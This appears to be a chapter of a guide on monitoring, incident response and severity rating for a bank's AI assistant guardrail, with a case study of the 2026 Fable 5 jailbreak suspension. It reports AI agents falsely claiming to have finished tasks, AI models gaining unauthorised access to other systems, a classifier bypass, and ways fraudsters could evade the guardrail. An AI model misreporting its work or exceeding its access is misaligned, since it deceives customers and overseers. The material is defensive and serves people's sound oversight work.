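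At the bank, people will complain when the guardrail blocks them. The victim of an unauthorised transfer will complain too, though perhaps not until the next statement arrives. A mother whose son has seen her balance may never find out. The bank should investigate every complaint about a possible miss, but a month without complaints is not evidence that the guardrail missed nothing.

Customers are especially unlikely to complain when the assistant tells them that everything is fine. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight families of AI models. He looked for agents that claimed to have completed a task when the records showed otherwise, for example by promising a refund that was never issued. In the airline and retail conversations, nearly half of the agents' failures included such a false claim.

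Advani trained a simple statistical detector to pick out conversations for people to check. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its alarms were wrong. At the same flag rate, the best AI judge found 13%. The judges seemed to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, and false claims usually contain that language. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

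In the simulations behind these results, about 7% of the conversations the detector sorted contained false claims. At the bank, flagging 10% of requests would mean checking 100,000 a day, and if false claims were rarer there, far more than half of the alarms would be wrong. Advani recommends using the detector only to decide what people should review. For anything important, he suggests comparing the agent's claim with the records. If the assistant says it has stopped a payment, the bank's software can check the ledger before the customer sees the message.

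### Running a new version silently

Before the bank changes its detector or policy, it can run the new version beside the old one. Both check the same live requests, but only the old version can block them. This method is often called shadow mode, and Pal and colleagues use it for every new policy at Uber. A version that passes moves to a limited share of traffic, where it can block requests, and then to all traffic. The previous version stays available in case the new one does worse.

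The most important requests to examine are those on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the bank's new version would let through 4,000 of the 10,094 requests that the old one blocks each day. Nearly all 4,000 are probably legitimate, so many customers would benefit. But if just 20 are violations, and the new version catches none that the old one missed, the catch rate falls from 95% to 75%. A reviewer who checked 100 of the 4,000 would more likely than not see no violations, and would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

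An overall improvement can also hide losses. *STRAL* (2026) compared ways of updating a system that screens security alerts. In one test, an update gained 3,000 detections but lost 2,328 that the original system had made. A stricter method allowed only updates that passed a check for such losses. It accepted one of 511 proposed updates, gained 1,935 detections and lost none, but it needed 25,550 labelled cases, compared with 2,000 for the method *STRAL* proposes. The bank should ask for gains and losses separately, because a fraudster needs only one method that the updated system no longer catches.

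Silent running can't reveal violations that both versions miss, or prove that the new version will block anything once it is switched on. After Wu enabled his observer's alarms, the observer reported that its findings affected the system's quality scores, but the scores didn't change. The bank should repeat its seeded tests immediately each time it switches on a new version.

### Changes that require a retest

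Rao and colleagues list the right timing for re-evaluation as an open question. Whatever schedule the bank chooses, it should also retest after any of these changes, even when the guardrail's own code is the same:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | It refuses less, or phrases its replies in ways the detector doesn't recognise | The full fixed list, the checks on replies, and expert attempts |
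| **Prompt** (the assistant's written instructions) | The assistant starts offering help that the policy forbids | The fixed list and a set of ordinary requests |
| **Tools** | A new action runs without passing through the guardrail | Seeded violations through every tool, with expert attempts if it moves money |
| **Policy** | Wording that fixes one category weakens another | Every category, including honest questions with alarming words |
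| **Language** | The detector catches less in the new language | Separate tests that fluent speakers have labelled |
| **User group** | Normal requests from business customers, such as large payrolls, look like fraud | Wrong blocks in that group, and the cost of a miss |
| **Vendor update** | A score of 0.70 no longer means what it did | Calibration and the fixed list, then a silent run |

Advani's detectors did worse when the setting or the models changed. On new tasks, his simplest detector ranked a false claim above a genuine success about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When he trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the figure fell to 70%. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought it back to about 80%. Detectors trained on conversations with models from 2024 also did worse on those with models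 from 2026, scoring 68% to 73%. Retraining may therefore require few new labelled examples, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

The amount of retesting should depend on how much traffic the change affects. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* found in its experiments that the share of activity passing through a faulty part was a better guide to whether tests would detect the fault than the share of the system that was faulty. A one-line edit to instructions used in every conversation can therefore matter more than a complete rewrite of a rarely used feature. Payments are an exception, since a rare fault there can still be expensive.

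Some of these changes happen without any decision by the bank. Customers may begin to write in another language, or a new scam may change what they ask. Engineers call this gradual change drift, and software can monitor for it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested drift alarms on four safety detectors. The alarms went off after 91.5% of the shifts introduced in the test, and in 5.6% of comparison runs without a shift. An alarm is a reason to test the guardrail, because it shows that the traffic has changed but not whether the guardrail has become worse.

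A drift alarm is useless if it goes off every day or if staff adjust it until it stops. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets the alarm level before monitoring begins. It takes the first 2,000 items of live traffic and replays them thousands of times to see how often a given level would cause a false alarm. The bank could use its first weeks of traffic the same way, as long as it has other evidence that the guardrail was working during those weeks.

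### What the logs cost customers

Most of this monitoring requires keeping and reading private messages. The son who asked about his mother's account, for example, also told the bank that she was in hospital. If staff review 1,000 requests near the threshold every day and find an average of 0.4 misses, they read about 2,500 customers' messages for each miss.

The bank can reduce the intrusion without giving up its evidence. Uber's routine monitoring uses identifiers and totals, not message text, according to Pal and colleagues. The company keeps text only for a sample, removes or reduces sensitive details, restricts who can read it, and deletes it after a set period. The bank could similarly record the decision, score, time and version numbers for every request, but keep the text only for blocked requests and a sample of the rest.

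Each of these protections removes information an investigator might want. If the bank deletes messages after 30 days, it may have nothing left to examine when a customer discovers a theft on a later statement. If it blanks out account numbers, a reviewer can't tell whether the customer asked about his own account. Replacing the numbers with labels such as "own account" and "another person's account" would be better. Rao and colleagues note that times and details of activity can be enough to identify someone, so removing names doesn't make a log anonymous.

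Seeded tests contain no customer data, which is a good reason to run many of them and have people read customer messages only to check what the tests can't cover. The bank's privacy staff should agree before launch on how many messages will be read, who will read them and when they will be deleted, because the loss of privacy can't be reversed once someone has read a message.

### One page for the executive

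A weekly page with eight lines is enough for the executive who accepted the residual risk, provided each line has a trigger and somebody who must act on it. The figures here are invented to illustrate a normal week at the bank.

| Indicator | This week | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic that went unchecked** | 0.02% | Above 0.1% in any hour, or one unchecked payment | Duty engineer switches off payments |
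| **Seeded violations stopped, worst category** | 133 of 140 | 5 of 20 missed in a day, or 14 of 140 in a week | Head of digital services restricts that feature |
| **Misses found by reviewing passed requests** | 3 | 8 in a week, or any with a score far below the threshold | Reviewer orders expert testing |
| **Legitimate requests wrongly blocked** | 0.9% | Above 1% | Head of digital services reviews the policy wording and threshold |
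| **Confirmed misses that customers or fraud staff reported first** | 0 | Any | Reviewer investigates and adds the case to the seeded tests |
| **Estimated violations per million requests** | 110 | Above 200 | Retail banking executive reconsiders the accepted risk |
| **Changes in use without a retest** | 0 | Any | Head of digital services reverses the change |
| **Days since staff proved that the monitors detect a disabled guardrail** | 12 | More than 31 | Reviewer marks the affected lines "unknown" |

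Unchecked traffic is the first figure to monitor because the other figures can look excellent while it grows. Requests can go unchecked when the guardrail times out and lets them through, when a new version of the app skips it, or when a message exceeds its length limit. If overlong messages were 2.1% of the bank's traffic, as they are of Uber's, and the bank let them through unchecked, 21,000 requests a day would bypass the guardrail, including about two violations. The catch rate on checked traffic would still be 95%, and any fraudster who discovered the limit could evade the guardrail by writing longer messages.

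A line without data should read "unknown". Wu found a monitor that had scored two measurements as passing although nobody had taken them, because a placeholder was in place of the results. The page should also show the number of cases behind each figure, as the second line does.

The bank should set the triggers before launch and record who changes them. The named person should be able to take the first action at any hour without calling a meeting.

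## What should happen when a guardrail fails?

When one of the bank's triggers goes off, the duty engineer has to find out what kind of failure it is, because making the guardrail stricter helps with only some failures and makes others worse.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What the bank might see | What to do first | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss** | A customer reports a payment she never asked for | Switch off payments through the assistant | Waiting until someone can explain the miss |
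| **Mass wrongful blocking** | Wrong blocks jump from 10,000 a day to 200,000 | Restore the previous version of the policy or detector | Lowering the threshold |
| **Outage** | The detector stops responding | Stop payments and account access, and let general questions through | Reopening without checking what got through |
| **Ignored alarm** | The guardrail blocked 40 attempts on one account, and nobody opened the alert | Protect the account, then read every other unopened alert | Retraining the detector, which was right |

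Suppose a careless edit to the policy raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 20%. These false positives then cost the bank about £1 million a day, twice what it would lose without a guardrail. The bank still shouldn't switch the guardrail off, because fraudsters would notice and make more attempts. It can instead restore last week's wording in minutes, if somebody kept a copy.

When the guardrail breaks, the system can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them. In an average hour, the bank receives about 42,000 requests, of which about four are violations. Failing closed would cost about £210,000 an hour in refused customers, while failing open would cost about £21,000 in missed violations. Failing open looks ten times cheaper only because these figures average over all requests, from questions about opening hours to transfers. Missed violations would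 also cost more if fraudsters noticed the outage. The bank should fail closed for anything that moves money or reveals account details, and fail open for the rest.

After an outage, the bank should run the unchecked requests through the repaired guardrail, so it needs to keep their text until then. If an hour's traffic went unchecked, the guardrail would flag about 420 requests, which staff could review in 14 hours.

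An ignored alert is a failure of the organisation. Someone who makes 40 attempts will probably get at least one through, and the alert was the bank's chance to step in first. It might have gone to a shared mailbox that nobody reads at weekends, and a better detector would not fix that.

Some of these failures involve no attacker, so a security team may not regard them as incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposes two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. A careless policy edit belongs in the second category. So does a case described in the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Air Canada's chatbot, which nobody had hacked, gave a passenger false information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

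### What guidance exists

NIST's general guide to security incidents, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), covers all kinds of computer systems. Raunak and Cihon ask whether it is sufficient for AI. They plan two further pieces of work, one on attacks and the other on misuse and malfunction.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the NIST guide to AI systems. Like OWASP's guide, it is a first version based on expert opinion, and neither includes a ready-made plan for a company. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is written for businesses that rely on AI for important operations.

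### Confirming the failure

Suppose a fraud analyst finds that the assistant has made three payments to the same unfamiliar account, and the customers say they didn't ask for them. An engineer looks up each payment in the log to see whether the guardrail checked it, what score it received, and which versions of the detector and policy were running. A tester then tries to reproduce the failure with a dummy account.

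The tester should try to reproduce the bypass more than once. As the Coalition for Secure AI notes, a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input. If a bypass works three times in ten, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time.

The bank should act on a credible report to protect customers' money, without waiting for confirmation, because a false alarm is cheap enough to risk. If payments make up a tenth of its traffic, switching them off for half an hour turns away about 2,100 requests and costs about £10,000, the same as two missed payments.

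### Rating the severity

OWASP recommends scoring an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions of impact and using the highest score as the overall rating. An incident that scores 4 for its effect on data is therefore critical even if every other score is 1 or 2, whereas averaging the scores would make it look moderate.

AI developers have been working on a different scale, for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the US government restricted access to its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, sets out four criteria:

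| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| **Breadth** | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
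| **Discoverability** | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the others describe how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in practice. In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds the four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated "informational".

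Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious because, in Anthropic's example, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

A later version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, this version uses nearly the same criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain still matters most. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. It also stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless.

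An incident at the bank could score zero and still do serious harm. A fraudster who persuades the assistant to empty an account may have done only what a telephone scammer could do, so the capability gain would be close to zero. Both frameworks concern help with cyberattacks, and neither measures what happens to the bank's customers.

The other three criteria are still useful to the bank, because they help predict how fast a failure will spread. The bank has to add the harm itself. Its own scale might look like this, with the highest rating in any row deciding the overall level, as OWASP recommends:

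| | Low | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People harmed** | None | 1 to 10 | More than 10, or anyone in physical danger |
| **Reversibility** | The bank can put it right the same day | The bank can put it right, but the customer misses a rent payment first | Nobody can undo it |
| **Ease of repeating it** | Skilled testers succeed occasionally | Anyone who knows the method usually succeeds | The method is public and usually works |
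| **Duration** | Hours | Days | Weeks, or nobody knows |

Suppose the assistant gives a violent man his former partner's new address. Only one person is affected and no money has moved, but the incident is critical on two rows, because the bank can't make him forget the address and she may be in danger.

For a critical incident, OWASP gives example time limits of 15 minutes to begin containing it, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. A bank can meet the first limit if it can switch off payments. Four hours may be too short to remove the cause if the supplier has to retrain the detector, and a team under that deadline might call a hasty patch a repair. The bank should set a strict limit for containment and let the repair take as long as testing requires.

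### Containing the damage

| Measure | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Tighten the threshold** | The missed requests scored just below it | More wrong blocks |
| **Remove a tool** | The harm depends on one action, such as a payment | Customers have to do that task another way |
| **Switch to the fallback** | A whole category of requests is unsafe | More work for staff |
| **Stop the system** | Nobody can tell what is affected | About £210,000 an hour |

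Before changing the threshold, an engineer should take a minute to check the scores of the three fraudulent payments. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.40 keeps the assistant fully available, but if each payment scored 0.05, the lower threshold would have blocked more honest customers without stopping any of the fraud. Removing the payment tool is the better choice here, since customers can still pay through the ordinary banking app.

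A fallback that can handle normal traffic may fail under the load of an incident. If the bank sent 300,000 account questions a day to its staff, answering them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours a day. For large volumes, the fallback should direct customers to the app or website and keep staff for people who can't use either.

Containment also depends on where the problem is. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends isolating suspect documents if the assistant looks things up, and clearing its stored memory if it remembers past conversations. For example, an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden an instruction remains dangerous until someone removes it.

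### Who may stop the assistant

The two main guides put different people in charge of shutting down a model. The Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, has an engineer do it, and lists the legal team as people to consult. OWASP has a model governance lead decide whether to roll back a model or use the "kill switch". Either arrangement could work, but if a company hasn't chosen one, two people may each wait for the other to act. Consulting lawyers during the incident is also hard to fit within a 15-minute limit, so the bank's lawyers should agree in advance on the conditions for switching off payments.

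The simplest rule for the bank is that people on duty can restrict what the assistant can do, but only the executive who accepted the residual risk can lift those restrictions.

| Decision | Who may take it | Does it need the executive? |
|---|---|---|
| **Declare an incident** | Duty engineer, head of digital services or reviewer | No |
| **Tighten the threshold or remove a tool** | Duty engineer | No |
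| **Restore an earlier version that passed its tests** | Duty engineer | No |
| **Stop the whole assistant** | Duty engineer for up to an hour, then head of digital services | No, but someone tells the executive at once |
| **Loosen the threshold or run without the guardrail** | Retail banking executive | Yes |
| **Notify customers and regulators** | Head of legal approves, and the communications team sends | No, but the executive sees the notice |
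| **Judge whether the repair works** | Reviewer | No |
| **Reopen payments** | Retail banking executive | Yes |

An earlier version of a guardrail can block less than the current one, so the duty engineer should restore only versions that the executive has already accepted. Engineers also need to know that nobody will punish them for an honest false alarm. If the last person who stopped payments had to explain the lost business to a committee, the next one will hesitate to stop them.

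### Saving evidence and finding other victims

The Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the evidence before containing the incident. The bank may not have time for that, but only some containment measures destroy evidence. Switching off payments leaves the logs intact, so the engineer can do it immediately. Clearing the assistant's memory could erase the only record of how an attack worked, so the engineer should copy the memory first.

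The bank needs to save the customer's messages, the assistant's written instructions, the documents the assistant read, its exact replies, and a record of every tool it used. The bank can't recreate the replies later by asking the model again. It also needs to save the versions and settings of the model, detector and policy, and it should suspend routine deletion of messages. If the supplier keeps its own logs, the bank should ask the supplier on the first day to preserve them.

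Evidence of this kind is often missing. LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI* reports that only 48% of 400 security decision-makers surveyed in Britain and the United States in September could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools. BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells technology to prevent unauthorised data transfers.

Once the evidence is safe, the bank searches its past traffic for the same failure. The search should go back to the last date the bank had good evidence that the guardrail stopped this kind of attempt. If the seeded tests never included such attempts, that evidence may come from the expert test in February, even though the first complaint arrived in June.

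The bank won't have the text of most old requests, because it keeps only a sample of those the guardrail let through. But the ledger contains every payment, so staff can look for other transfers to the same receiving account, then for first-time payments made soon after the assistant read a document. The search also has to cover requests that were wrongly blocked. If a faulty policy blocked customers who were reporting fraud, some of them may still be losing money.

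### Whom to tell, and by when

The company should first notify customers who can still protect themselves. A customer whose address has leaked needs a phone call within minutes, even if no one has explained the failure yet. OWASP recommends deciding in advance who needs to know about each kind of incident and how to reach them, including through a channel outside the company's own systems.

AI-specific reporting duties mostly apply to the companies that develop AI, so the bank's most urgent legal deadline probably comes from data-protection law.

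| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK GDPR** | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Personal data breaches, to the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely | In force |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | In force |
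| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Providers of those systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption | Takes practical effect with the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 |
| **California SB 53** | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
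| **New York RAISE Act** | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Under the UK GDPR, the bank must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The EU's high-risk category for AI includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but probably not an assistant that only answers questions and makes payments. A bank with customers abroad may have further duties. The Coalition for Secure AI lists separate rules for financial firms, health data and critical infrastructure, as well as breach laws in all 50 US states, and recommends getting legal advice, which is much easier before an incident.

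A company can meet a reporting deadline that starts at discovery and still report an incident long after it happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). No reporting deadline would have helped the affected organisation during those months, because nobody knew about the incident. Monitoring after launch therefore matters as much to the bank's customers as the 72-hour limit does.

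The rules on AI incidents may change. In the United States, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a proposal that would override state rules on reporting critical incidents and have frontier developers report to the Commerce Department instead. The British government's proposals of November 2026 are closer to the bank's situation. According to LBC, they could require covered organisations to monitor what their AI agents do, notify others affected by an incident, and preserve evidence of what went wrong. The bank would want to do all three even without a legal requirement. Ministers would have to consult and get Parliament's approval before the measures could take effect.

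### Repairing, retesting and reopening

The repair should address the cause of the failure. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes between flaws in design, faulty implementation, operational failures and new forms of attack. If the guardrail never checked payments made through the mobile app, a better detector would not help. If the detector missed an unfamiliar kind of request, training it on the three known examples might teach it to recognise only those three.

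Sometimes the best repair is a change outside the guardrail. The bank could let the assistant pay only people the customer has paid before, and require customers to make all other payments in the app. A fraudster who discovered a new way around the guardrail would then find it much harder to move money to his own account.

The reviewer should test the repair on the original attempts, on many variations of them, and on the full fixed list from before the incident. As in the tests before launch, 59 independent variations with no misses would be enough to support the 95% claim. The list should include legitimate requests, because a repair that stops the fraud by blocking every first-time payment would also stop people from paying a new landlord. The reviewer should then add the new attempts to the seeded tests.

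The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring the service in stages, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at important points. The bank might reopen payments to 5% of customers with a £100 limit, and expand over two weeks if the seeded tests and the ledger show no new misses. Before signing, the retail banking executive should see an updated estimate of the residual risk, because the old one assumed that no reliable bypass was in circulation, which the incident disproved.

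The coalition also suggests holding a review within one or two weeks to find faults in the system rather than blame individuals. Each action from the review needs an owner and a deadline.

### How ready companies are

Most organisations (71%) have run no exercises for AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the *2026 State of Cyber* survey by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff. Only 3% have mature, formal runbooks (written instructions for handling a particular kind of incident), and 30% haven't begun to address their response.

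ISACA also asked UK businesses how quickly they could stop an AI system in a crisis. According to TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could*, 59% didn't know, and 21% were confident they could do it within 30 minutes, which is twice OWASP's example limit for containing a critical incident. Only 38% of respondents named the board or an executive as accountable for an AI incident, and 20% didn't know who was responsible.

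Neither article gives the number of respondents, so the figures are hard to judge. ISACA also benefits from concern about readiness, because it owns the institute behind an AI maturity model that it recommends to companies. A business that doesn't know how quickly it could stop its AI may still be able to do so quickly, and could find out in an afternoon by timing someone as they shut it down.

BSI surveyed 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026 for *The cost of AI failure*. Mynavi News reports that 75% had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 92% of those had experienced more than one. The definition of failure was broad and included false answers, unsuitable chatbot replies and agents that didn't work as intended. Among those with a failure, 44% reported wasted working time, 30% a security breach and 27% a financial loss. Only 47% of the organisations had a process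 for managing AI incidents.

These surveys cover all kinds of AI incidents and don't show how many companies could handle a failed guardrail. But they suggest that an executive shouldn't assume that a plan exists or that anyone has tested it.

### A two-hour exercise for executives

The bank can test its plan with the people who would use it: the retail banking executive, the head of digital services, the reviewer, the duty engineer, and the heads of legal, communications and customer service. Someone who doesn't own the guardrail runs the session and reveals the scenario one stage at a time.

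| Minutes | What the participants learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **0–20** | It is 4 p.m. on a Friday, and many customers have just received their salaries. Three have lost a total of £14,200 through payments that the guardrail scored at 0.05. All of the day's seeded tests passed. | Whether to switch off payments, and who does it |
| **20–45** | An engineer offers to lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.40, which he expects to triple the number of wrong blocks. | Whether to accept |
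| **45–70** | A search finds 38 more payments over 19 days. The assistant has also told a man his former partner's new address. An alert about the receiving account has gone unopened for 12 days. | How severe the incident is, whom to tell tonight, and what to tell them |
| **70–95** | The supplier sends a repair. It stops the original attempt 60 times out of 60, but only 41 of 60 variations. The head of digital services wants payments working by Monday. | What to reopen |
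| **95–120** | Nothing new | What to change, who will do it, and by when |

During the first stage, the duty engineer should actually switch off payments in a test copy of the system while someone times it. If the engineer waits for the executives to finish talking, the exercise has already revealed a fault. The passing seeded tests are a distraction because they did not include this kind of fraud.

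The group should reject the lower threshold because the payments scored far below it. In the third stage, the leaked address alone makes the incident critical, and somebody should phone the woman before drafting anything for the regulator. The head of legal then has the harder task of deciding whether the bank became aware of the breach that afternoon or 12 days earlier, when the alert arrived. The answer affects how much of the 72 hours is left.

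The repair isn't good enough to reopen payments, because it stops 68% of the variations and the bank's claim requires at least 95%. If the reviewer has tested the restriction, the executive could allow payments only to people the customer has paid before and keep all other payments switched off over the weekend. If the executive wants to reopen everything because the supplier's first result was 60 out of 60, they should first hear how many of the other 60 attempts got through.

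The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises with varied scenarios. The bank's next exercise could start with a policy edit that blocks 200,000 legitimate requests a day. The same people would then have to decide how to let customers back in without also letting in the fraudsters.

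## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about proving a guardrail?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, because of a single reported bypass of its guardrail. Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer for 19 days. It also published more about the guardrail than suppliers usually do, so the case helps show how much such evidence can prove.

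### From launch to return

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Anthropic considers it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and had classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic said at launch that when a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would see a notice.

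Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls these extra blocks a safety margin. If the margin is wide, someone who gets slightly past a classifier should reach only material that was unlikely to do harm. The bank's threshold formula supports the same choice whenever a miss does far more harm than a wrong block. Here, a wrong block usually meant that a weaker model answered, while a miss might help someone sabotage a power supply.

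Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests, though the Institute had made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic had also warned that people would find narrower bypasses.

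Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon reported the finding to the Commerce Department rather than directly to Anthropic, even though Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor.

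At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

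On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### The government, Anthropic and their critics

The government said the bypass gave users of Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The White House feared disruptive cyberattacks, potentially on a large scale, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but his statement included no technical findings.

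Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that security staff do every day with other models. It argued that if every developer had to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, nearly all launches of frontier models would halt. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

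Outside critics focused on that process. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, argued that companies need to know in advance what standard they have to meet, and questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all. It disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". He had an interest too, because OpenAI had just limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

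These complaints are about procedure and don't settle whether the bypass was dangerous. That depends on what it let users do that they couldn't already do by other means, which people can test.

### What the weaker models could do

To test this, Anthropic gave other models the same work. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

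This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little, but much weaker evidence about what else the bypass could expose. If a tester got past the bank's guardrail and asked only for the branch's opening hours, the harmless answer wouldn't show whether the same method could reveal a customer's balance. A stronger test would use the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and count how often Fable 5 completes them. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it describes only tests of other models on the vulnerabilities in the report.

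The result also doesn't show that the guardrail worked. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case that its classifiers would normally block as a precaution, so by its own account something got through that should not have. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should stop. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is listed as low risk, and much of it falls inside the safety margin. Developing exploits is listed as high risk, and the classifiers are supposed to block it. The exploit demonstration may have been a more serious miss than the rest of the report, depending on how complete the code was.

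If a supplier publishes such a list only after an incident, readers may suspect that it wrote the list to fit what had happened. The bank can avoid this suspicion by stating in its claim, before launch, which requests must never get through and which it blocks only as a precaution.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

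The figure is evidence that Anthropic repaired this fault, but it isn't a catch rate for Fable 5's guardrail, because it covers only one way of misusing the model. Suppose that two of the bank's five daily misses come from one bypass. A repair that stops over 99% of those attempts would leave about three misses a day and raise the catch rate from 95% to 97%. If a worse guardrail missed 50 violations a day, the same repair would leave about 48. Both owners could truthfully say that they now block over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique.

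The figure is incomplete even as a measure of the repair. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made, and supporting a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 independent attempts with no misses. It also does not say how much the attempts differed from the examples used to train the classifier. As in the bank's exercise, a repair can stop the original attempt every time and still miss many variations of it.

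### What the government's testers added

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

Government testers with a reason to be sceptical are a better source than the supplier alone. But this is the supplier's summary of their opinion, and it omits how many attempts they made, which ones succeeded and what the testers could see. A reviewer would not accept it in place of the test report the bank requires from its own testers. The Miami Herald goes further and reports that CAISI "independently tested and approved" the new safeguards. Anthropic mentions only testing and agreement, and CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and then lifted them.

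CAISI's favourable opinion also covers the old safeguards, which the government had just treated as inadequate. If CAISI rated both versions extraordinarily strong, its opinion can't explain why the model was suspended with the old safeguards and released with the new ones. The opinion and the suspension are compatible if a guardrail can be very strong overall and still have one weakness. In that case the government needed a rule for how serious a weakness must be to justify withdrawing a product, and no agreed rule existed.

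### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic proposed its four severity criteria to fill this gap. Applied to the reported bypass, they give something like this:

| Criterion | Public evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Weaker models matched the reported results, but officials claimed Mythos-level capability | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, high on the officials' claim |
| **Breadth** | Several vulnerabilities, with no account of other kinds of attack | Low or moderate |
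| **Ease of weaponisation** | One exploit demonstration and no reported attack | Unclear |
| **Discoverability** | Specialists reported it privately within three days of launch | Low at first, higher as details spread |

The scale rates any bypass with a capability gain of zero as "informational", whatever its other three scores. The bypass would get that rating based on Anthropic's evidence, but could score near the top of the scale if the officials' claim was right. Using the scale in June would therefore have narrowed the argument to measuring the capability gain, though it would not have ended it. A tester trusted by both sides might have made that measurement in days.

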